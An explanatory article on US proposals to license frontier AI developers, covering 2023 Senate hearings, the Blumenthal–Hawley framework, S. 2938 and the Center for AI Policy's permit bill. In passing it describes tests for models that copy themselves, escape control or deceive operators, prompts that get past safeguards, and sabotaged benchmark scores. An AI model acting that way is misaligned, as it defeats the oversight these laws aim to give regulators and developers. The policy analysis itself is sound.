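# Licensing proposals requiring frontier AI developers to demonstrate safety before training or deployment

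## What is a safety license for frontier AI, and why was one proposed?

A safety license for frontier AI is a government permit that a company would need before it could legally train or release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The term excludes systems that only recommend videos or compose music. To get the license, the company would have to convince a regulator that the model is safe enough. Governments already require similar approval for medicines, aircraft, power plants and banks. In 2023 and 2024, US senators, advocacy groups and researchers proposed extending this approach to AI, but Congress enacted none of their proposals.

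### Where a license could apply

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that made the early case for licensing, divided the life of a frontier model into development, deployment and post-deployment. Development starts with a plan, in which the company chooses its data, algorithm and training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure 10^26 FLOP recurs in licensing proposals. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 12,000 such chips running at full speed would need about three months.

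Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes certifying AI models roughly as the US government certifies aircraft, puts the largest training investment at $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024. A regulator would therefore have few applicants, at least while capable models stay expensive.

During training, which can take several months, engineers save "checkpoint" copies that they can test before the run ends. They then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. By then, the company's own staff and paid testers are often using the model. Deployment, which here means giving outsiders access, comes later. The company may offer a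 chatbot, sell programmers a connection to the model, or publish its weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone can run and alter it. The model's abilities keep growing after deployment because customers retrain it on their own data, connect it to other software and find better ways of prompting it.

A regulator could require a license before training, before internal use or before release, and could attach conditions that last as long as the model is in service. Requiring a license before training gives the regulator the most control, but with no model to test yet, it can review only plans and forecasts. Before release, the regulator can test the finished model, but someone may already have stolen a copy, and the company may have used the model for months.

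Legislators also have to choose whether to license companies, models or training runs. Banks are licensed as companies and don't need approval for each loan, whereas drug makers need approval for every new drug. Anderljung and colleagues noted in passing that an AI law could take either approach. Under a company license, a developer could keep training new models as long as it maintained its security and testing, and the regulator would enforce the rules mainly by revoking the license. Under a model license, the regulator would review each model separately. To license a training run, it would have to judge the developer's plan before the model existed. The choice matters most when a careful company builds a dangerous model, since a company license wouldn't by itself stop the release.

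People easily confuse licensing with milder rules that also make companies run tests and file paperwork. The difference shows when the government does nothing.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | May it release the model if the government stays silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that it, or its model, exists | Yes |
| Reporting | Hand over facts such as training compute, test results or accidents | Yes |
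| Audit | Let outsiders check its work against a standard | Yes, unless the law ties release to the result |
| Self-certification | Declare that it meets a standard | Yes |
| Penalties after the fact | Meet a binding standard or risk a fine | Yes |
| License | Persuade a regulator first | No |

Real schemes mix these approaches. A license holder usually has to file reports and admit inspectors as well. A law can also treat the regulator's silence after a deadline as consent, which changes the scheme considerably.

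### Who has to prove what

The last column of the table covers the burden of proof, the duty to make the case. An invented example shows why it matters. A company wants to release a model, and the regulator worries that it could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. The company recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless stand-in task. Five of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who use a search engine. The gap is ten percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −15 to +35 points. The results are consistent both with a model that doesn't help and with one that more than triples an amateur's chances.

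If the law treats a gain of ten percentage points or more as dangerous, this trial can't prove the model either dangerous or safe. The model would therefore go on sale if the government had to prove danger, but be withheld if the company had to prove safety. A bigger trial might settle the matter, but even if both groups had the same success rate of about 20%, each would need around 125 people for the confidence interval to exclude a ten-point gain. The burden of proof therefore also decides who pays for the bigger trial and who loses out while it runs.

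A license makes the developer responsible for showing that a model is safe. Who bears this burden matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. The choice then depends on whether it is worse to delay a harmless model for some months or to release a dangerous one that nobody can recall.

### Two Senate hearings

The idea had some public support by the time it reached the Senate in the spring of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents backed a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April 2023 survey in which 70% did.

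On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization with large defense contracts, testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he asked only that companies be required to report large computing clusters, training runs and models to the government, such as clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The only licensing in the statement concerned chips.

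In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress could learn from its failure to act when the internet arrived. "I think we need a licensing regime," Matheny replied. His main worry was that others would steal or download models built in the United States and use them to develop cyber and biological weapons. He wanted the government to be able to forbid the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability, and to demand "certain guarantees of security before they are deployed." Such a regime would be closer to arms export controls than to drug testing. He was skeptical of a pause in AI development, which he thought would be nearly impossible to verify internationally. He said the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity.

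Four weeks later, on May 16, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and asked whether Altman's tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take the license away.

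When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman described an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and that the models of 2023 did not need one.

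Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a license. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. That is hard to apply to a license to develop a model, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this problem two months later. They wanted a definition that companies could apply before training, which pushed them toward inputs like compute, but they acknowledged that increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold as algorithms became more efficient.

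The other industry witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. She doubted that a new agency was necessary, and when Graham asked about licenses, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes." Hirono reasonably objected that a regulator learns little about a general-purpose model by sorting AI by use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

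Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency, and that September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licensing. However, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan wasn't "ready for prime time." Altman's own enthusiasm later faded. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, he was telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a similar shift among other industry leaders.

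### Borrowing from drugs and aircraft

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, proposed the most specific model. He wanted a review like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, before a company released an AI system to 100 million people. The applicant would have to "make a safety case" and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can safely use its system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Most of the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 did not use the term. They called for test results, risk assessments and compliance with standards. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why those results are enough to show that the system is safe. In the example of the 40 amateurs, the developer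 would have to argue that they resemble the people who might cause harm, and that the stand-in task is as hard as the real one.

*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety. The United States adopted this approach for drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide caused birth defects,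 mostly abroad, amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. The other popular precedent is aircraft certification, in which the Federal Aviation Administration approves a design once the manufacturer has shown that it meets a list of requirements.

One important similarity is that AI developers and drug makers both know far more about their products than the government or the public does, and approval forces them to share that knowledge. But a pill has the same ingredients five years after approval, while a model can gain new abilities as soon as someone connects it to new software. FDA inspectors were also able to track down the remaining 234 gallons of elixir, but no inspector can do that with a model file that thousands of people have downloaded.

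### The argument of July 2023

Anderljung and colleagues wrote the fullest early defense of licensing. The 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and they cautioned that not every author endorsed every claim. They began with three features of frontier models that make ordinary regulation a poor fit.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to emerge suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Safeguards on a released model also fail, because users keep finding prompts that get around them. Models can spread beyond their intended users, too. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users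 had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent under $600 turning LLaMA into a weaker imitation of ChatGPT.

Anderljung and colleagues then considered progressively stronger government measures. Voluntary certification helps build standards and expertise, but they thought it would probably fall short. A supervisory authority could go further by publicizing violations, imposing fines and excluding offenders from the market. They agreed that the threat of large penalties is a strong incentive, but penalties are imposed only after a violation. The case for a license therefore rests on how large the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. A company can pay only what it has, and a fine cannot recover a stolen model. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing to cover only models whose potential harms were so serious that remedies afterwards would be insufficient.

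A deployment license, modeled on drug approval, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. According to the proposal, this might not be enough for models that could cause large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be sold because the developer uses them to make other products. For these reasons, the proposal suggested adding a development license. A developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run.

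Approval at the development stage is unusual, but it has precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass security assessments and admit inspectors. The Select Agent Program is probably the better comparison, because it guards against theft and accidents at facilities that don't sell anything to the public.

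So what would an applicant have to do? Anderljung and colleagues proposed four safety standards.

- Assess the risks thoroughly, by testing for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends.
- Bring in outside experts with enough access, time and skill to test the model properly, and send their results to a regulator or publish them.
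- Follow a fixed protocol that links the level of risk to the terms of release.
- Keep watching after release, for instance by repeating a lighter assessment every three months, and tighten the restrictions if the risk has grown.

The release protocol treats inconclusive evidence more leniently than the word "license" suggests. If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer may release the model with careful monitoring and limits on who can receive the weights. After a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move into the safe category. The company in the earlier example could probably go ahead on these terms. If testers do find a severe risk, the developer must show with high confidence that its safeguards work. If it can't, it should keep the model locked up and consider deleting it. All this assumes that the developer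 can still withdraw the model, so the paper advises against publishing weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

They also wrote that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities," where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Applied to the models of 2023, it could have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risks. This restriction is in tension with their premise that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because the evidence that justifies a license may then emerge only after the model that needed one. They partly addressed this by relying on a forecast, presuming that the next generation of models could be dangerous and exempting anything below a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP.

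The paper warned against acting too early. Rules written while the science is young could lock in the wrong tests, and the evaluations of 2023 were neither standardized nor objective. Heavy requirements could slow safety research. A regulator without its own experts would depend on the companies it oversees and could end up serving them (regulatory capture). Licenses could concentrate power in the few firms that hold them, drive developers to countries with laxer rules, or give a corrupt government a power to abuse. The paper suggested subsidies for smaller developers and cooling-off periods before officials could take industry jobs. It still recommended that governments start immediately by setting standards, requiring reporting and hiring experts, so that a licensing regime would have something to enforce if the risks came to justify one.

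## What did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework require?

The July 2023 paper recommended having standards and expertise in place before any licensing. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, put licensing first in their framework for a US AI law, a one-page outline. They announced it on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

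### The licensing paragraph

The page, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal published, has five headings. Licensing comes first and gets five sentences.

The framework would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. People worried about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, because it could do so much, whereas a facial recognition model does one thing and its danger depends on whether it is used to unlock a phone or to help police scan a crowd. By including GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, the framework also went further than Altman's proposal to license only later systems.

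To hold a license under the framework, a developer would have to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and adverse incident reporting.

The framework required developers to have the programs, including one for testing. The company whose pathogen trial with 40 amateurs was inconclusive would have met the testing requirement because it had a testing program and ran a test. The framework didn't specify what result the test had to produce or what the company had to do if the result was bad. A regulator might have interpreted "risk management" to include a duty to act on bad results, but the senators set no level of safety that an applicant had to demonstrate.

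The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses to check that the programs were real. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators, both former state attorneys general, wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. States could then act on violations that the federal regulator ignored, though developers might face different interpretations of the same rule in different states. The body would also report on technological developments and on AI's economic effects, such as job losses. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to prevent capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry, but the senators did not say what those rules would be.

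The other four headings cover legal liability for harms, export controls, transparency (including a public database of models and incidents), and protections for consumers and children.

### What the page left open

Anyone drafting a bill from this paragraph would have had to answer at least these questions:

- How capable does a general-purpose model have to be before its developer needs a license, and who moves the line as models improve?
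- Does the license apply before training, before internal use or before release? The paragraph covers companies "developing" models, but the only testing it mentions comes before deployment.
- Does one license cover a company, or does every new model need its own?
- How long may the oversight body take, and what happens if it never answers?
- What must it find in order to grant a license, and may it refuse a company that has all four programs?
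- Can a rejected applicant appeal?
- What is the penalty for operating without a license?

Supporters made their own assumptions about what the framework left out. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* quoted Daniel Colson, the head of an AI policy group, praising the framework's "licensing requirements for training and deployment," but the framework mentions no license for training. Blumenthal said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to draw comments.

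*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, published by the Center for AI Policy on October 24, 2023, gave the most detailed answer on which models would need a license. The Center, an advocacy group that later wrote its own licensing bill, wanted Congress to write specific thresholds into the law and require a license for any model that crossed one of them. The oversight body could adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved. The Center suggested using "effective compute," a measure that the AI company Anthropic uses in its own safety policy. If a better algorithm gets the same capability from half the computation, a training run that uses it counts as twice as large.

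The Center also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, and gave autonomous transportation, demand forecasting and fraud detection as examples. This would have narrowed the framework, because a self-driving system can kill people and a fraud detector can freeze the wrong person's account, so both could count as "high-risk" in the sense that facial recognition does. The Center was mainly worried about catastrophes, while the senators were also concerned about civil rights.

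For models that did need a license, the Center wanted the regulator to look more closely at three subjects. The developer would describe its technical safeguards and their known limits, explain which parts of the model it planned to share, with whom, and how it would prevent other access, and submit analyses of the model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself and deceive people. This is much closer to a real application than the four named programs. But the regulator would only have to "consider" or "understand" this information, and the Center did not say which findings should lead it to reject an application. The company with the 40 amateurs would therefore have to submit its results without knowing whether they were good enough.

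The Center seems to have recognized why such a line is hard to draw. It argued in its remarks on liability that AI changes so quickly that any sufficiently specific standard of care risks becoming obsolete within a few years, so it wanted developers to pay for harms above $100 million whether or not anyone could prove negligence. A licensing standard could become obsolete just as quickly for the same reason.

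Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that the government has to define safety, responsibility and the harms companies should prevent before it can license AI companies. CSET offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of things that have gone wrong with AI systems, as a starting point. Such a record is useful for facial recognition, where wrongful identifications can be counted, but much less useful for an engineered pandemic, which would have no past cases.

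### The September 2023 hearing

On September 12, four days after the announcement, the senators' Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was the most supportive of the framework. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) backed licensing for a small class of highly capable models and said that most AI models, which do narrow tasks such as translation, needed no new legislation. He wrote that a licensing regime must ensure that development and deployment "achieve defined safety and security objectives." That is closer to a standard than anything in the framework, though Smith didn't say what the objectives should be. He did suggest requiring testing by inside and outside experts, advance notice of large training runs, and risk assessments with several checkpoints.

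Smith also wanted to license data centers. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements and know who their customers were, and developers of highly capable models would have to deploy them in licensed facilities. Microsoft sells data-center services, so it had a commercial interest in the idea. The deployment rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines. Smith acknowledged that the effect on open-source models needed more thought.

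Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, though developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared the model's developer to Boeing, which needs certification before it can sell a new plane to United Airlines. The company that builds the model would get the license, and a customer that put the model into an office program would not need another.

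Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover whichever models were most powerful at the time or set a fixed level of capability. Smith admitted this was one of the hard questions. He said GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and only a handful of companies could afford to build something like it, which made it relatively easy to regulate. But an academic might build a cheap open-source model that did four things well, one of which might help create the next pandemic virus. Smith did not want a license that only a few big companies could get, or one that people needed for harmless work. His example is a serious problem for the framework, because the cheap model might be neither "sophisticated" and general-purpose nor intended for a high-risk use.

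William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, would have tied any license to the application, with more scrutiny for a model that chooses a medical procedure than for one that controls a building's temperature. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as "science fiction." He also argued that licensing development would be impractical, because the parameters of most models fit on a large USB drive and people who couldn't train a model in the United States would train it somewhere else. Nvidia sells the chips for that training, wherever it happens. The portability he described is also a problem for his own proposal. A deployment rule can bind a company that sells a service, but it does little about a copied file on an offline machine, as Ossoff pointed out.

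Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-checking. He praised the framework for combining several tools, but his warning fits its licensing paragraph, since a company can maintain testing and risk management programs without making its product any safer. Hartzog preferred duties of loyalty and care, rules about design, and outright bans. He would have prohibited biometric surveillance in public spaces, including facial recognition, whereas the senators proposed to license the companies that make facial recognition technology.

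Smith said that licensing was "indispensable" in some high-risk cases but could not address every harm, and that existing agencies would have to learn to assess AI in their own fields. Senator John Kennedy said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a carefully designed bill of this kind, and he expected them to take small steps.

### The 2025 bill

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which is much more precise than the framework. The bill drops the framework's independent licensing body and would instead give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program to test advanced AI systems.

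The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Changing the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing another act, whereas the Center for AI Policy had wanted a regulator that could change it as algorithms improved. The bill defines developers broadly to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, so a small firm that heavily retrained a large open-weight model could fall under it.

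Developers would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the department whatever materials were needed to run it, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system, including by publishing its weights, without complying. Violating any of these requirements would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A hundred days of noncompliance would therefore cost at least $100 million, roughly the price of a frontier training run in 2024. Internal use wouldn't count as deployment, but a company would count as a developer once it took steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for materials long before release.

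The department would then test for "adverse AI incidents," including weaponization by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that deceive their operators or escape their control. Its red teams (people who try to make a model behave harmfully) would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Some definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario," for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

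After testing, the developer gets a formal report on the risks. The department cannot fail the model, so a company that cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The bill therefore makes access to the model a condition of deployment but does not require any level of safety. This reverses the burden of proof in a license, since the government would have to design the tests, run them and interpret the results. In the pathogen example, the department would have to recruit the extra amateurs. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding.

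One ambiguity could bring the bill closer to licensing. *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie's summary for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that developers would have to submit systems for testing before deployment. The bill requires developers to "participate" without defining the word or specifying that testing must be finished before release. If the department decided that participation meant waiting for the results, it could delay a model for as long as the tests took, because the bill sets no deadline for them. On the more natural reading, a developer that has handed over everything the department asked for may release the model even if the department has not responded. By the definitions used earlier, that makes the bill a strict reporting and testing law, not a license.

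The bill keeps licensing only as something for Congress to consider later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results, and then update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This sequence is close to what the July 2023 paper recommended. Chemical Facility Security News called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" already and predicted that it was certain to turn into active regulation. The fines support the first claim, but the second is a guess about future Congresses, which could ignore the plan.

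The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no later action. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents had hacked into outside systems, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote, and Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

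## How would permits have worked under the Center for AI Policy's model bill?

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presented the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on April 9, 2024, almost eighteen months before S. 2938. The Act was model legislation, which an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will adopt it. A company would need permission at four separate points, and its staff could go to prison for carrying on after a refusal. S. 2938, by contrast, would let the government test a model but never reject it. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued that AI companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully on their own. The bill covers nearly all the issues that the Blumenthal–Hawley outline left open. The main exception is how safe a model must be to get a permit.

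The Center had posted a version of the bill a month earlier, on March 11. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), it wrote that the bill corresponds to the fourth "line of effort" in a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. That line of effort recommends licensing. The Center praised the plan as a whole but did not endorse every suggestion in it.

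### The agency and its tiers

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Unlike the senators' framework, the bill spells out conflict-of-interest rules. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favors regulating frontier AI, reviewed the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*. He worried about the revolving door but thought these rules might be too harsh. They would keep almost everyone with recent experience training a frontier model out of the agency's top jobs. To attract other talent, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many posts.

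The agency would sort models into four tiers of concern. At first, any model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP would be "low-concern," and its developer would apparently have no obligations to the agency. This threshold is a hundredth of the one in S. 2938, and a cluster of 12,000 chips would pass it in a day. Mowshowitz thought it should have been higher.

A model above this threshold is at least "medium-concern," meaning it has a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose a major security risk. The developer must register a training plan that names the people responsible, the maximum compute, the location and the purpose. The plan must also include the model's final benchmark scores, which is strange, as Mowshowitz noticed, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer must test the model every month. If it scores 80% on any benchmark the bill specifies,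 the developer must report this and stop training, because the model now belongs in the next tier.

The Center's bill uses compute to decide which developers have to run tests, and the test results to decide which of them have to apply for permits. This is a fairly neat answer to Sam Altman's problem of how to apply a capability threshold to an untrained model. The monthly schedule is a weak point. If a model crosses 80% the day after a test, the same 12,000 chips could put another 3 × 10^25 operations into it before the next test, which is thirty times the amount that first brought it under the rule.

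A "high-concern" model has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or has capabilities at or very near the frontier. The second condition means the most capable new models would need permits even if testers had found nothing alarming. A grandfather clause would exempt existing systems.

### Four permits for one model

High-concern models need four kinds of permit, each with its own criteria.

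| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One planned system, with the features named in the application | Capability forecast, reasons for thinking it safe, compute budget, plan for surprises |
| Weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
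| Deployment | One final version, for one set of users | Evidence of alignment, plans for tracing, monitoring and shutdown, remaining dangers |

Under this bill, a developer would have had to apply again for every new model and every substantial change to an old one. It would also have needed a new application to substantially expand the cluster or the user base, or to add a feature that the training permit did not mention. The meaning of "feature" is unclear, which would have left companies unsure when to apply. When Mowshowitz asked Google's chatbot Gemini to interpret the clause, its speculative answer was that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, but a change that made the model faster would not.

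Developers of specialized systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected to including image generators and argued, with good reason, that a model's underlying capabilities matter more than its stated use. A company could adapt a powerful general model to recommend films, and the adapted model might still retain what it had learned about viruses. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, saw a related problem in how it treats narrow purposes. Predicting supply and demand accurately might require a model that captures much of how the world works, though the Center had listed demand forecasting among the harmless uses in 2023.

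### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company wants to train Heron, a hypothetical general-purpose model that it expects to be among the most capable in the world. It plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take its 12,000 chips about a month. Because Heron would be a frontier model, the company would have to apply for a permit before it starts training.

For the hardware permit, the company explains how it checks the identity of anyone who rents the machines and how it keeps out hackers and thieves. The training application is harder. The company must specify the maximum capabilities it intends Heron to have, explain why those would be safe, and give a theory that predicts how Heron's abilities will develop.

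It could base the theory on smaller models. Suppose models trained with 3 × 10^22, 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP scored 30%, 42% and 54% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Each tenfold increase in compute added 12 points, so Heron should score about 62% halfway through training and about 66% when finished. The company also has to plan for the forecast being wrong, including measures up to a full halt and a way of telling the government. Under a strict plan, the engineers would stop the run if Heron scored 75% at the halfway point, even though a high score is normally good news. They would then try to find out what else they had failed to predict.

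The rest of the application covers a compute ceiling and a schedule, measures to keep Heron from escaping during training and to detect intruders, and a list of who in the company and the government will learn what, and when. The agency also scores the applicant on its insurance, its plans for reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities," its resources, its reputation, and its willingness to do what it has promised. A newcomer would have trouble demonstrating that forecasting ability because it has no earlier frontier models to point to.

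Three judges decide each permit application. The agency draws them at random from a pool of "AI Judges," who are people appointed by the administrator. Private technical experts help the panel, which is supposed to finish within 60 days, though the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to do so. The company can't proceed without a permit, so it has to wait if the panel is late. Four applications in a row could take 240 days even if every panel met its deadline. Filing for the hardware, training and weights permits together would presumably cut that to 120.

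A panel can approve, refuse, ask for revisions or attach conditions. The conditions listed in the bill include outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired hackers try to break in), limits on compute, and watermarks that identify the model's output. The agency can also make the company buy insurance.

Once Heron is finished, the company applies to deploy it. The company must provide evidence that Heron is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, meaning that it reliably does what its developer intends, even in situations outside its training. The company also needs plans to trace Heron, monitor it, shut it down if necessary, keep it out of places without adequate AI safety laws, and prevent later changes such as retraining or plug-ins from making it more dangerous. The panel then considers whether Heron could speed up AI research, survive and copy itself without help, or contribute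 directly to a catastrophe, for instance through hacking or a biological weapon.

Suppose the company's evidence on biological weapons is the inconclusive trial with 40 amateurs. The company has to persuade the panel, so the result counts against it. But it can't work out how much the result counts, because the bill leaves the scoring rules and the standard for approval to the agency, which must update the criteria at least once a year.

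The form of those rules would matter as much as the criteria. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment. If each were worth ten points and the pass mark were 60, a model with full marks on seven and zero on biological weapons would score 70 and be approved for deployment. A minimum score for each consideration would prevent this. Mowshowitz wanted most of the criteria turned into "clear rules and hard requirements," partly to avoid deciding permits by adding up points in this way, and partly because a company could spend heavily on training and then lose its permit for reasons it could not have foreseen.

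A rejected company can appeal to a fixed board, which may look at the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants extra chances on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, while a licensing agency should mainly worry about approving a dangerous model. If each body had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving one, a single appeal would raise the overall chance to 19%. But a company that draws an unusually strict panel needs some remedy, and according to Robins, the bill also gives a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who isn't cautious enough.

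### Prison terms and the top tier

The heaviest penalties are for people who knowingly defy the agency. Training a model after a refusal, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and ignoring an emergency order are all felonies, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. Mowshowitz disliked that this gives a developer that expects a refusal an incentive not to apply, since it would then face a much lighter sentence. He also thought that intentionally sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny should be a felony, not a misdemeanor. That seems right, since the boundary between the medium and high tiers depends on honest scores.

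A company with a permit could still be sued. The bill imposes strict liability, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It also rules out the defenses that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment.

The bill leaves the strictest tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, mostly undefined. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to define such systems and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. It would have to consider whether the model's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the model is robustly aligned, and whether the model is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security. Being inherently unable to do these things is a much higher bar than being trained to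 refuse, because a model that declines to explain how to make nerve gas still contains the explanation, and someone may find a prompt that gets it out.

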